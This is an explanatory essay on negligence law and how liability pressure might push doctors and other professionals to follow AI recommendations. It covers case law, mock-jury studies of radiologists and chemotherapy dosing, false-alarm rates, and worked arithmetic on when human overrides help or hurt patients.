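# Whether legal pressure to follow AI harms or benefits patients and clients

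## How negligence law could push professionals to follow AI

Negligence is the part of civil law that lets a person injured by someone else's carelessness recover money for the injury. Courts compare doctors, solicitors, accountants and other professionals with competent members of their own profession, not with an ordinary person. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the circumstances, and a professional who falls below it is negligent.

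The standard of care changes as tools improve, and some artificial intelligence (AI) tools are now better at a task than the people who use them. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points to a neural network that beat expert examiners at detecting ovarian cancer on ultrasound. Such a system is statistically superior, meaning that on average it makes harmful errors less often than professionals do on the same kind of case. If courts come to expect professionals to use these systems or follow their recommendations, a doctor or lawyer who prefers her own judgment takes a legal risk.

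A professional may change her behaviour long before any court rules on whether ignoring AI advice is negligent. Liability pressure is the effect that fear of a lawsuit has on a professional's choices, whether or not a court would impose liability. Some writers expect this pressure to protect patients and clients from many human mistakes. Others expect it to hurt people whose cases are unusual, or to take decisions away from patients and clients.

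### What an injured patient has to prove

A claimant must show that the professional owed her a duty of care, that the professional breached it, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. She must show that each of these is more likely than not.

Suppose an AI system marks a small spot on a chest scan, but the radiologist decides it is an old scar and reports the scan as clear. A year later the patient has advanced lung cancer. Duty and harm are not in dispute. To prove causation, the patient needs evidence that treatment a year earlier would probably have changed the outcome. The hardest dispute is over breach, which the radiologist's mistake does not prove by itself. The law does not expect doctors to be perfect, as *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) points out, and some patients do badly even after the best care. The patient has to show that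 a competent radiologist would not have dismissed the mark.

### How courts decide what a competent professional would do

Traditionally, an American patient suing for malpractice had to show that the doctor departed from generally accepted practice, which other doctors described to the jury. Relying on custom makes verdicts predictable and keeps judges from inventing medical standards. But it sometimes punishes the wrong people, because a doctor who tries a better method risks liability if it goes badly, while a colleague who stays with the old one has a ready defence.

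English courts start from a version of the same idea. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint, precautions that doctors disagreed about at the time. The patient lost, because a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997), in which a child died after doctors did not intubate him, added the requirement that the supporting opinion withstand logical analysis. The doctors won that case too, but the requirement has some effect. Berz cites *Marriott* (1999), in which the court found it indefensible not to refer a patient for available diagnostic tests, since even a small chance of very serious harm outweighed the trouble of testing.

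A different method weighs costs against risks directly. The American judge Learned Hand put it as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. A precaution is required when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a second reading by an AI system costs $10 a scan and prevents one missed cancer in every 2,000 scans, and suppose a missed cancer does $400,000 worth of damage. Then P × L is $200, twenty times the burden, and a hospital that goes without the second reading is negligent on this test even if every other hospital does the same. (The figures are made up. Real ones would have to include the cost of false alarms.)

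American medical law has been moving from custom towards this kind of reasoning. By 2009 almost half the states had replaced customary care with a standard of reasonable care, according to a count that Froomkin and colleagues cite. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements of the law many courts follow, took the same step for medical malpractice. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) calls this a "fundamental shift" in the institute's position. Juries may now sometimes override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards, at least in states that adopt the new text. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) warns doctors that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

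### The tugs without radios

Lawyers cite *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), which predates the formula, for the proposition that a whole trade can be negligent. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. An easterly gale caught them off New Jersey and two barges sank. Hand had to decide whether the tugs' owner should pay. Other tows on the same route had heard a weather report, noticed the falling barometer and sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs missed the evening forecast, which was worse than the morning one, because their radio sets did not work. The sets belonged to the crew, and the owner neither supplied nor inspected them.

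The owner had a reasonable argument from custom, since only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios. Hand rejected it in a passage that Whitney, in *The T.J. Hooper*, reprints for economics students. He reasoned that a working set cost little and gave great protection, and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts, not the trade, ultimately decided what was required.

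Judges have rarely found doctors negligent when they followed their profession's own standard. The Supreme Court of Washington did so in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), holding an ophthalmologist negligent for not giving a cheap glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although the profession's standard did not call for one. Critics attacked the ruling, and no other court followed it directly. Still, its reasoning extends easily to a cheap AI system that finds tumours doctors miss.

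The comparison with AI is only partial. A radio supplies a forecast, and the master of the tug decides what to do about it. Hand assumed that a master who heard the evening report would have run for shelter, so the court never had to consider one who heard it, judged the forecast mistaken and sailed on. The radiologist with the marked scan is more like that second master.

### Own it, consult it, follow it, step aside for it

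Courts, or the insurers and hospitals that try to anticipate them, could impose at least four separate duties to use AI, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating these as one. First, they could expect a hospital to own a proven system. Second, they could expect its doctors to consult the system before deciding. Third, they could expect deference, which means acting on the system's recommendation because the system gave it, despite one's own contrary judgment. Fourth, they could expect full displacement, in which the system decides in the professional's place and nobody reviews the decision or can change it.

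A rule that helps at one step can do harm at the next. In an invented example, radiologists misread 60 of every 1,000 scans of a certain type and an AI system misreads 40, including 20 that both misread. If the only question is whether there is a tumour, doctor and system disagree on 60 scans. The system is right about 40 of these and the doctor about 20. A doctor who always follows the system makes 40 errors instead of 60. A doctor who knew exactly when to overrule it would make only the 20 errors they share.

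No real doctor knows that. If all errors are equally bad, overriding the system's recommendations reduces the total only if the doctor is right more than half the times she does it. She is right in only a third of the disagreements overall, so she has to choose carefully which recommendations to override. A duty to consult the system leaves that choice to her, and she may make it badly. A duty to follow the system results in 40 errors. Full displacement also results in 40, probably at lower cost, but only while the system works as well as it did in testing. Froomkin and colleagues note that ageing scanners or a new type of scanner can degrade its predictions.

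The Hand formula works well for owning and consulting an AI, since the burden (B) of each is mostly money and time. The burden of the third step, following the AI, includes the injuries this will cause when the doctor was right. A court that compared only average error rates would leave those injuries out of B.

### Two predictions about where the law is heading

Froomkin and colleagues argue that once a system is demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, a hospital that does without it will fall below the standard of care in American malpractice law. They count a system as better only if it reduces false alarms or missed cases without increasing the other. They expect the change to come fast because software can run anywhere, and any clinic that can send a digital image can use it, whereas a new scanner or surgical technique needs expensive equipment on site, retraining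 and years of watching for side effects. The pressure would come first in states that judge doctors by reasonable care. In states that still judge them by customary practice, it would come later, once most specialists had adopted the system, and would affect those who had not.

A doctor who overrules a system with a much better record takes, in their words, "a terrible malpractice risk". But they also hold that a doctor who believes the system's diagnosis is wrong has a duty to step in, and that following a ludicrous diagnosis could be gross negligence. A doctor could therefore be liable for wrongly overriding the system or for wrongly following it, and the legally safer course will usually be the one with better statistics behind it.

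They fear that hospitals will stop paying for specialists whom the law no longer requires. New data for training and checking the systems would then come mostly from the systems' own diagnoses, and errors would become hard to notice. They therefore want the standard of care itself to require meaningful participation by a human doctor. They also want new rules on overriding the machine that balance the value of human judgment against the individual patient's interest in the best result. They admit that this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor, and that cost-cutting could replace the doctors even if malpractice law did not.

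Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, three scholars of health law, argue instead that existing law discourages doctors from following AI when it recommends unusual treatment. In their example, the customary migraine drug is safe enough, but an AI system recommends an unusual one with worse side effects. If the doctor prescribes the customary drug and the patient does badly, the doctor will typically escape liability, even though the system was right. If the doctor follows the system and the unusual drug injures the patient, the doctor will probably be liable. A cautious doctor will therefore use AI to confirm what she already planned to do. Price, Gerke and Cohen accept that following AI may one day become part of the standard of care, but they expect the law to protect older practices for a long time, because many American courts excuse a doctor who follows a respectable minority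 of the profession. Froomkin and colleagues had already argued that this defence should fail where the minority simply refuses to modernise.

The disagreement is partly about how quickly courts will give up custom, which nobody can settle yet. It also arises partly because the examples involve different kinds of decisions. In the migraine case, an AI recommendation conflicts with an accepted treatment. In the chest scan case, the AI only reports a suspicious spot, and investigating such spots is already customary care. A radiologist who dismisses the finding therefore cannot use custom as a defence and has to argue that competent colleagues would have read the image as she did. The pressure to follow AI will probably arrive first in diagnosis, while in treatment the older pressure to follow custom may last for years.

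### The law in late 2026

Judges have decided very little of this. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (2026) finds little case law on duty, causation or the division of blame when patients say that an AI tool injured them. In England, the closest thing to guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), a legal statement that is not binding, though English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the taskforce, wrote in the statement's foreword that "few cases have yet reached the courts" (quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*).

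The taskforce concluded that a professional can be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who goes without an extremely effective and affordable cancer detector, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in more transactions than people could check, and a solicitor who does not tell a client that software might help review a mass of documents. All three concern owning or consulting a tool. The taskforce also wrote that a professional who does not oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent, which is difficult to reconcile with any duty to let the AI decide.

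Whether negligence law requires professionals to follow AI is unsettled. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), expects the *Bolam* test to remain central. A doctor who overrides an AI's recommendation would then need the support of responsible colleagues, and their support would need a logical basis. Berz argues that an AI's statistical superiority alone does not create a duty to defer to it.

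Evidence may matter as much as legal doctrine. If a doctor never consulted an AI system, the patient has to prove what it would have reported, and Clyde & Co point out that this may be difficult to reconstruct. If the doctor consulted the system and disagreed, the hospital's records may well contain its warning. Causation is therefore easier to prove against a doctor who overrode the system than against one who never consulted it. A professional who notices this has a reason to follow the system's recommendations or to avoid using it at all.

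Doctors are already worried about legal liability involving AI. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite proper use (Bettelheim and Owens 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Ten days later, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim 2026) reported research suggesting that doctors who reject AI advice are more likely to lose in court.

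### Three ways to measure the benefit

Whether this legal pressure is good for patients and clients depends on how one measures benefit. The obvious measure is average outcomes, meaning how many people suffer a harmful error and how bad the errors are. By that measure, the radiologist in the hypothetical example should follow the system unless she is unusually good at choosing when to override it.

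Averages don't show how harm is spread among people. In the same figures, always following the AI spares 40 patients an error but exposes 20 others to one that their doctor would have avoided. If those 20 are a random draw, most people would accept the policy in advance, since each person is more likely to be among the 40. The policy is harder to justify if the 20 share a rare disease or come from a group that the training data barely covered, because then the harm falls on the same people every time.

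The remaining measure is control over one's own affairs. A patient may prefer a shorter life with less pain, and a client may want to settle a claim even when the odds favour fighting it. English law already protects some of this control. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to tell patients about the alternatives and about material risks, meaning those a reasonable person would consider significant. A doctor who passes on an AI system's recommendation without mentioning a material risk may be negligent if the patient, properly informed, would have chosen something else, even if the recommendation was medically sound.

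## What mock jurors and medical experts penalise

Courts have decided too few AI cases to show how a jury would treat a doctor who overrode a system's recommendation, so researchers test this with invented cases. They write a short story in which a patient is harmed, randomly vary one or two details between readers, and ask each reader to judge the doctor. Readers were often harsher on doctors who had rejected correct advice, which suggests that liability pressure to follow AI has some basis in what ordinary people think. No experiment tested whether readers would side with whichever was usually more accurate, the doctor or the system.

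### One patient, four stories

Price, Gerke and Cohen had predicted that existing law would discourage doctors from following AI recommendations for unusual treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, using a story closely based on one of theirs. A woman with ovarian cancer needs chemotherapy, and her hospital's AI system recommends a dose. In half the versions it recommends the standard 900 mg every three weeks, and in the other half 4,500 mg, five times as much. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. The patient is harmed in every version.

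In March 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, matched to the population by age, race and sex, and showed each one version. After excluding people who failed comprehension checks, they had 1,356 answers. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

The researchers compared the ratings with four models of how jurors might think. Under the follow-AI model, accepting the system's advice always looks more reasonable than rejecting it. Under the follow-standard-care model, jurors consider only whether the doctor gave the usual dose. Under the follow-both model, jurors give credit for each, so accepting standard advice earns the best rating, while a doctor who rejects unusual advice gets credit for standard care but not for following the system. Under the discretionary model,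 jurors leave the choice to the doctor and rate all four decisions about the same.

The follow-both pattern fitted the scores best. Accepting standard advice scored 5.77 and rejecting it 3.87. When the system recommended the unusual dose, accepting scored 5.09 and rejecting 4.55. That difference is small, but it runs against the prediction, because a doctor who gave the customary dose instead gained no protection.

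The gap between 5.77 and 3.87 overstates the influence of the AI, because the doctor who rejected standard advice also gave five times the normal dose. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 when the AI had recommended it and 4.55 when it had not. Doctors who gave the unusual dose scored 5.09 when the AI had recommended it and 3.87 when it had not. Participants rated doctors 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose, whether or not the AI had recommended it. They rated doctors 1.22 points higher for following the AI at either dose, nearly twice as large a difference.

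Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked whether most physicians would have made the same choice. This suggests the result might hold in states where juries still judge doctors by customary practice, as well as in those that use reasonable care.

### The same patient in Germany

German courts have no malpractice juries. Judges usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, so doctors' views matter more there than the public's. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave the chemotherapy story to German physicians and to German and American adults. They told participants to imagine a lawsuit in which everyone accepted that the treatment had caused the harm, and the only question was whether the decision was reasonable.

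The paper came out in September 2026, but the American and German adults answered in 2023 and the German physicians in 2023 and 2024. After exclusions, there were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table shows their average ratings beside those from 2020.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
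|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejects | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual | Accepts | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07. This is a misprint, since the scale stops at 7, and the paper's own confidence intervals imply a figure of about 6.07.)

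All three new groups rated a doctor lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. None clearly distinguished between accepting and rejecting unusual advice, and Tacconelli and colleagues call those two ratings statistically equivalent. That is fair for the two lay samples but less certain for the physicians. There were only 248 physicians, so the data don't rule out that they rated accepting unusual advice up to two-thirds of a point higher than rejecting it.

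The American result was in the same direction in 2023 as in 2020, but smaller. For the same dose, the system's support raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023. The two studies recruited through different survey companies, so the drop may not mean that Americans had become more sceptical of AI. Still, the 2020 figures are probably at the high end of estimates of the legal pressure.

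German adults cared more about whether the dose was standard. They rated a doctor who gave the unusual dose almost the same whether the system supported it (4.80) or not (4.73). The physicians rated accepting the system's advice at about 6, whether the advice was standard or not. Tacconelli and colleagues place them under the follow-both model too, but the interaction that model predicts was not significant in this group, and the follow-AI model describes their ratings about as well. The sample of physicians is too small to settle which model fits better. It also came from four academic hospitals, whose staff may be more comfortable with new tools than court-appointed experts are.

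Even the worst-rated decision in 2023 scored above the midpoint of the scale in every group, so the average participant leaned towards thinking that a careful doctor could have made it. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that a jury would find against the doctor. To learn how often one might, researchers have to ask participants for something closer to a verdict.

### A missed bleed and a missed tumour

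In a 2025 paper in the journal *NEJM AI*, Brown University psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. They used two stories, one in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, and another in which the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) notes that the participants were "only everyday people", with no radiologists among them.

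Each participant read one of five versions, which differed only in the information about AI. The radiologist was wrong in all of them. Some participants learned how often the AI erred. The researchers set its false omission rate (the share of its all-clears that are wrong) at 1% and its false discovery rate (the share of its alarms that are false) at 50%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage of participants who sided with the patient for each version.

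| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Support for the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher when the system flagged the bleed and the radiologist did not than in the version without AI. It was about 6 points lower when the system also missed the bleed, but that difference could easily be chance. An all-clear from the system did little to help the radiologist's defence unless participants also heard how rarely its all-clears were wrong.

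Bernstein attributes the penalty to a belief that AI is "magic" and never errs. That is probably part of it, but the jurors also had a sensible reason to be harsher, because the alarm showed that the bleed was detectable and the radiologist had dismissed a warning about it. In hindsight, that warning seems more convincing than it did at the time. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once somebody has pointed it out to the jury.

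Telling participants the rate of false alarms removed the penalty in the bleed case, where support for the patient dropped from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the cancer case, support dropped only from 78.7% to 73.1%. The researchers suggest participants may have reacted to the severity of the outcomes or to the diseases themselves. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that such simple figures can have a big influence on juries, but the cancer result suggests that a defendant should not rely on this effect.

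It is also unclear what the participants took the 50% figure to mean. If half of a system's alarms are false, then before anyone looks at the scan, a flagged patient has a 50% chance of having a brain bleed. Under Learned Hand's formula, that is a strong reason to order another test. Many participants seem instead to have taken the figure to mean that the system was unreliable, and forgiven the radiologist for ignoring it. Nobody told them how often radiologists err on such scans, so they could not tell whether the radiologist or the system deserved more trust.

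The radiologist's most favourable result in the study, 34%, came when an AI with a low rate of missed bleeds had missed the same bleed she did. This makes some sense, since a bleed that a good detector misses is presumably hard to see. But it means that disclosing error rates can both make it safer for a radiologist to override an alarm and reward her for accepting an all-clear, including one she should have questioned.

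### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026 Bernstein and his colleagues published a second experiment with the brain bleed, this time in *Nature Health*. The patient, a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke, needed a CT scan before doctors could safely give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes any bleeding worse. The AI flagged a bleed, the radiologist reported none, and the drug caused irreversible damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other he read it without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and wrongly found no bleed both times.

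AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of the 142 people who read about the single reading (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 who read about the double reading (52.9%). The second figure is close to the 56.3% from the earlier experiment, which involved no AI.

The patient suffered the same injury with or without the double reading, but the double reading provided evidence of care. Participants may have thought that a radiologist who formed his own view first and then reconsidered it had taken the alarm seriously. This suggests that a careful override is easier to defend than a quick one, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that liability pressure forces doctors to obey AI. The experiment could not show whether double reading also catches more bleeds. A hospital might adopt it because it protects patients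 or merely because it looks good in court, and Bettelheim points out that radiologists may not have time for it.

### From a survey to a courtroom

Participants in all of these studies read a short text and answered alone. Real jurors hear days of testimony, including from opposing experts, and then argue with each other. A defence expert could explain that the mark looked like a harmless calcification that most colleagues would have ignored. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say jurors might tend to believe whichever expert favours the AI. In England, judges almost always decide negligence claims without a jury, and expert evidence is central to the *Bolam* test. For courts like these, the German physicians' ratings are a better guide than any of the lay results, but they come from a single scenario about one drug.

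These experiments asked participants to judge the doctor and gave them nobody else to blame, so they may not have captured how blame shifts in a trial. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript and a bad weight-loss plan. About a third put some of the blame on the AI system. When the researchers explained that a system cannot bear legal fault, those jurors often shifted that blame to the person who had used it or to the victim. If participants in the medical studies were lenient towards doctors who followed bad advice because they privately blamed the machine, a real jury might be less lenient. No one has yet tested this with a doctor as the user.

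There are few actual verdicts to check these findings against. Guha and Mello, two Stanford researchers, reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, not all of them in health care. KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) reports that Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits so far. More may come later, as they did with earlier imaging technologies. In Berlin's data from Cook County, Illinois, cited in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the first lawsuit came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

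Jurors' views matter even though most malpractice claims settle before trial, because lawyers settle for amounts that depend on what they think a jury would do. If defence lawyers believe that an ignored alarm makes a case much harder to win, they will pay more to settle it, and insurers and hospitals will warn doctors against ignoring alarms.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

In both radiology experiments, the system either flagged the abnormality or missed it along with the radiologist. It never raised a false alarm in any version. In practice, false alarms are very common, even from accurate systems, because most people scanned do not have the disease.

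*ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on imaging AI, describes a system that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lung. It detects 94% of clots and correctly clears 95% of patients without one. If 1,000 people are scanned and 30 have a clot, the system flags about 28 of those 30 and about 49 of the other 970, so 63% of its alarms are false. For brain bleeds, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that around 40–50% of alarms are false among unselected emergency patients. The 50% false-alarm rate that Bernstein's participants heard was therefore realistic.

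How useful an alarm is also depends on who is reading the scan. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, a study of emergency scans, the AI system caught six of the twelve bleeds that trainees had missed, but found no bleed that senior radiologists had missed. It also raised 101 false alarms. A rule that made everyone act on every alarm might help the trainees' patients but do little for the senior radiologists' patients except add tests.

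The jury in a lawsuit doesn't see the alarms that a doctor was right to dismiss. Suppose, using invented figures, that a radiologist dismisses 100 alarms in a year and is right about 98 of them. Those 98 patients have no reason to sue. One of the other two sues, and the jury sees one dismissed alarm and a badly injured person. If the radiologist responds by acting on every alarm, two patients a year avoid a serious injury and 98 have a scan, a hospital stay or a change of treatment that they did not need. That may be a good trade-off when the next step is a quick second scan, but it is a poor one when the next step is a lung biopsy.

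Deferring to AI can also be dangerous. The stroke patient in Bernstein's story needed t-PA if there was no bleed. If the AI had falsely flagged a bleed and the radiologist had deferred to it, doctors would probably have withheld the drug, and the stroke could have left permanent damage. That patient could sue too, but no one has tested such a case on mock jurors. The nearest evidence comes from the chemotherapy studies. Whenever the doctor in those studies accepted the AI's advice, the advice was bad and the patient was harmed, yet American participants still rated accepting it as the more reasonable choice on average. Jurors may therefore judge a doctor less harshly for a mistake made by following AI than for one made by overriding it.

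That advantage does not mean that following is always the legally safer course. Tobia and colleagues point out that the risk of liability has two parts:

risk of liability = probability of harm × probability of being found liable if harm occurs

Suppose jurors would find against 75% of doctors who harmed a patient by overriding a system and 50% of those who did so by following it. (These figures are invented too.) Overriding is then legally safer only if it harms fewer than two-thirds as many patients as following does. A doctor who is sure the system has made a terrible mistake will still override it. But in closer cases, where overriding would harm, say, 20% fewer patients, the doctor has a legal reason to follow the system anyway.

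The incentive is more lopsided with false alarms. A needless follow-up scan seldom injures anyone badly enough to justify a lawsuit, so the doctor who orders it runs almost no legal risk, even if it worries the patient and costs them money. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the cost of disagreeing "is too high", and that patients then bear the cost of the extra care. Bernstein expects more defensive practice, meaning tests, treatment or advice given mainly to reduce the risk of being sued.

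In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 American radiologists who read scans remotely with a commercial bleed detector. Of these, 32.3% said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the detector, and 30.8% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Two of the 65 said they trusted the detector when it conflicted with their first impression, so most of those who felt vulnerable cannot have felt that way because they thought it was probably right. One radiologist wrote that the detector could "frame" them. The survey did not cover whether any of them had ordered an extra scan because of it.

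## The argument that the pressure corrects human error

The radiologists in that survey disliked feeling legally exposed when they overrode a detector. Some people would reply that patients need professionals to feel a little of that exposure. If a system errs less often than the people who use it, a professional who rejects its advice will usually make things worse, and the threat of a lawsuit is one way to stop her from rejecting it.

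Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The AI system makes fewer harmful errors than professionals do on the same kind of case.
2. When professionals override the system, they make results worse on balance.
3. Liability changes what professionals do.
4. The change reduces harm.

Each premise needs its own evidence. A system can be better than doctors on average, and doctors can still improve on it if they override it only where it is weak. Even if most overrides are mistakes, fear of a lawsuit might deter doctors from making the good ones but not the bad ones. Researchers have directly tested whether systems err less than people and whether overrides make results worse. The evidence on whether liability changes behaviour, and whether the change is for the better, comes from the record of earlier malpractice law.

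### Judging people against the computer

Ryan Abbott, a professor of law at the University of Surrey, takes the argument furthest within negligence law. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes that once computers are safer than people at a task, and practical to use, courts should judge conduct by what a computer would have done instead of what a reasonable person would have done. *Reasonable Robots* (Abbott, 2020) presents this as part of a symmetrical principle that the law should discourage both people and AI from doing what the other does more safely.

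Abbott's main example is driving. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. Today the driver may escape liability if a reasonable driver could not have stopped in time. Under Abbott's standard, the child's lawyer would show that the same model of car stops in about 100 feet when software is driving, and the driver would have to pay.

Negligence law can seem harsh on a driver who did her best, because it does not generally accept a person's best as a defence. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court held a man of below-average intelligence to the standard of ordinary prudence. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes later explained that a man born "hasty and awkward" causes his neighbours as much trouble as a careless one. Abbott expects computers to put every human driver in the same position, held to a standard she may be unable to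 meet.

Abbott also argues that it is less fair to leave a victim without compensation when a machine would have prevented the accident than to charge people for harm they could not have avoided. The patient in the chest scan example could object on the same grounds, since her hospital's system marked the tumour a year before anyone treated it.

That is a good reason to compensate her. It is a weaker reason to discourage overrides, because some patients suffer avoidable injuries when a radiologist follows a wrong recommendation that a careful colleague would have rejected. A doctor who overrides a system also differs from someone who insists on driving when a machine would drive more safely. The driver puts strangers at risk for her own freedom, while the doctor is trying to help the person who bears the risk, and sometimes succeeds.

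Abbott would not apply the standard to a defendant if no suitable computer existed, if she could not get one, if it cost too much, or if there was an overriding reason to keep a person in charge, such as a regulation requiring it. People could still drive under the standard, but at their own risk.

The standard also depends on the particular accident, not on average safety. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a human driver overall but half as safe on ice. A woman who is driving herself skids on black ice and hits someone. A court that asked whether sensible people use self-driving cars would hold her liable for choosing to drive. Abbott wants the court to ask whether the computer would have avoided this accident. It probably would not have, so she would not be liable. By the same reasoning, a doctor would not be liable for missing a rare disease that the system would also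 have missed.

Abbott's standard has a side effect, however, when the computer gives advice instead of acting. A driver does not know what the computer would have done, but a doctor has its recommendation on her screen, and by copying it she meets the standard every time. If she overrides it and is wrong, she falls below the standard. If she overrides it and is right, the patient is fine and nobody sues, so she gains nothing in law. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would never override, even when she was fairly sure that the system was wrong. The duty to step in that Froomkin and colleagues describe would avoid this result. (Emanuel and others, in a 2026 essay in *JAMA*, go the other way and argue for taking the professional out of some decisions.)

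### Pricing a missed cancer

Abbott cites Learned Hand's formula, which is easy to apply when a hospital is deciding whether to buy a system. Suppose an AI tool costs $50 a scan. Radiologists who use it miss 14 cancers in every 10,000 scans instead of 20, but they also send 100 more healthy people for follow-up. A missed cancer does $300,000 worth of harm and a false alarm $2,000. (All these figures are invented.)

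| | Per 10,000 scans | Per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the tool | $500,000 | $50 |
| Cost of 100 more false alarms | $200,000 | $20 |
| Harm avoided by catching six more cancers | $1,800,000 | $180 |

The burden is $70 a scan and the harm avoided is $180, so a hospital that does not use the tool is negligent under this test. The result holds even if the figures change fairly substantially. To reverse it, the extra false alarms would have to cost more than $130 a scan, which would take more than 650 of them at $2,000 each, or 100 at more than $13,000 each. A false alarm might cost that much if it leads to surgery, but rarely will if it leads to another scan.

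This supports a duty to own and consult the tool, but not a duty to obey it. The figure of 14 missed cancers is for radiologists who use the tool and sometimes overrule it. They might miss more or fewer if they always followed it, and finding out requires looking at the cases in which they overruled it.

### When an override helps

Take a decision with two options, such as tumour or no tumour. When a doctor overrides the system, one of them is right and the other is wrong. Each right override therefore turns a wrong decision into a correct one, and each wrong override does the reverse:

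correct decisions = system's correct decisions + right overrides − wrong overrides

When all errors are equally bad, overriding the system helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. This threshold is the same however accurate the system is, but it is harder to reach when the system is more accurate.

Suppose the system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor overrides it 80 times and is right in 30 of these and wrong in 50, so the number of correct decisions falls to 880. If she had picked the 80 cases at random, she would have been right in about eight, because the system is wrong only one time in ten. She did almost four times better than that, but her overrides still made the results worse. If the system were right 99% of the time, a random override would be right once in a hundred, and she would still need to be right more than half the time to improve the results. As systems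 improve, doctors have to become much more selective for their overrides to help.

Now suppose that legal pressure cuts her overrides from 80 to 20. The result depends on which 20 remain.

| | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor always follows the system | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| No legal pressure | 30 | 50 | 880 |
| Pressure leaves mostly good overrides | 15 | 5 | 910 |
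| Pressure leaves mostly bad overrides | 5 | 15 | 890 |

Both outcomes under pressure are better than 880, because in both cases most of the overrides it prevented were wrong. But a total of 890 is still lower than the total with no overrides. Pressure could also do harm overall. If it stopped all 30 right overrides and only ten of the wrong ones, the total would fall to 860.

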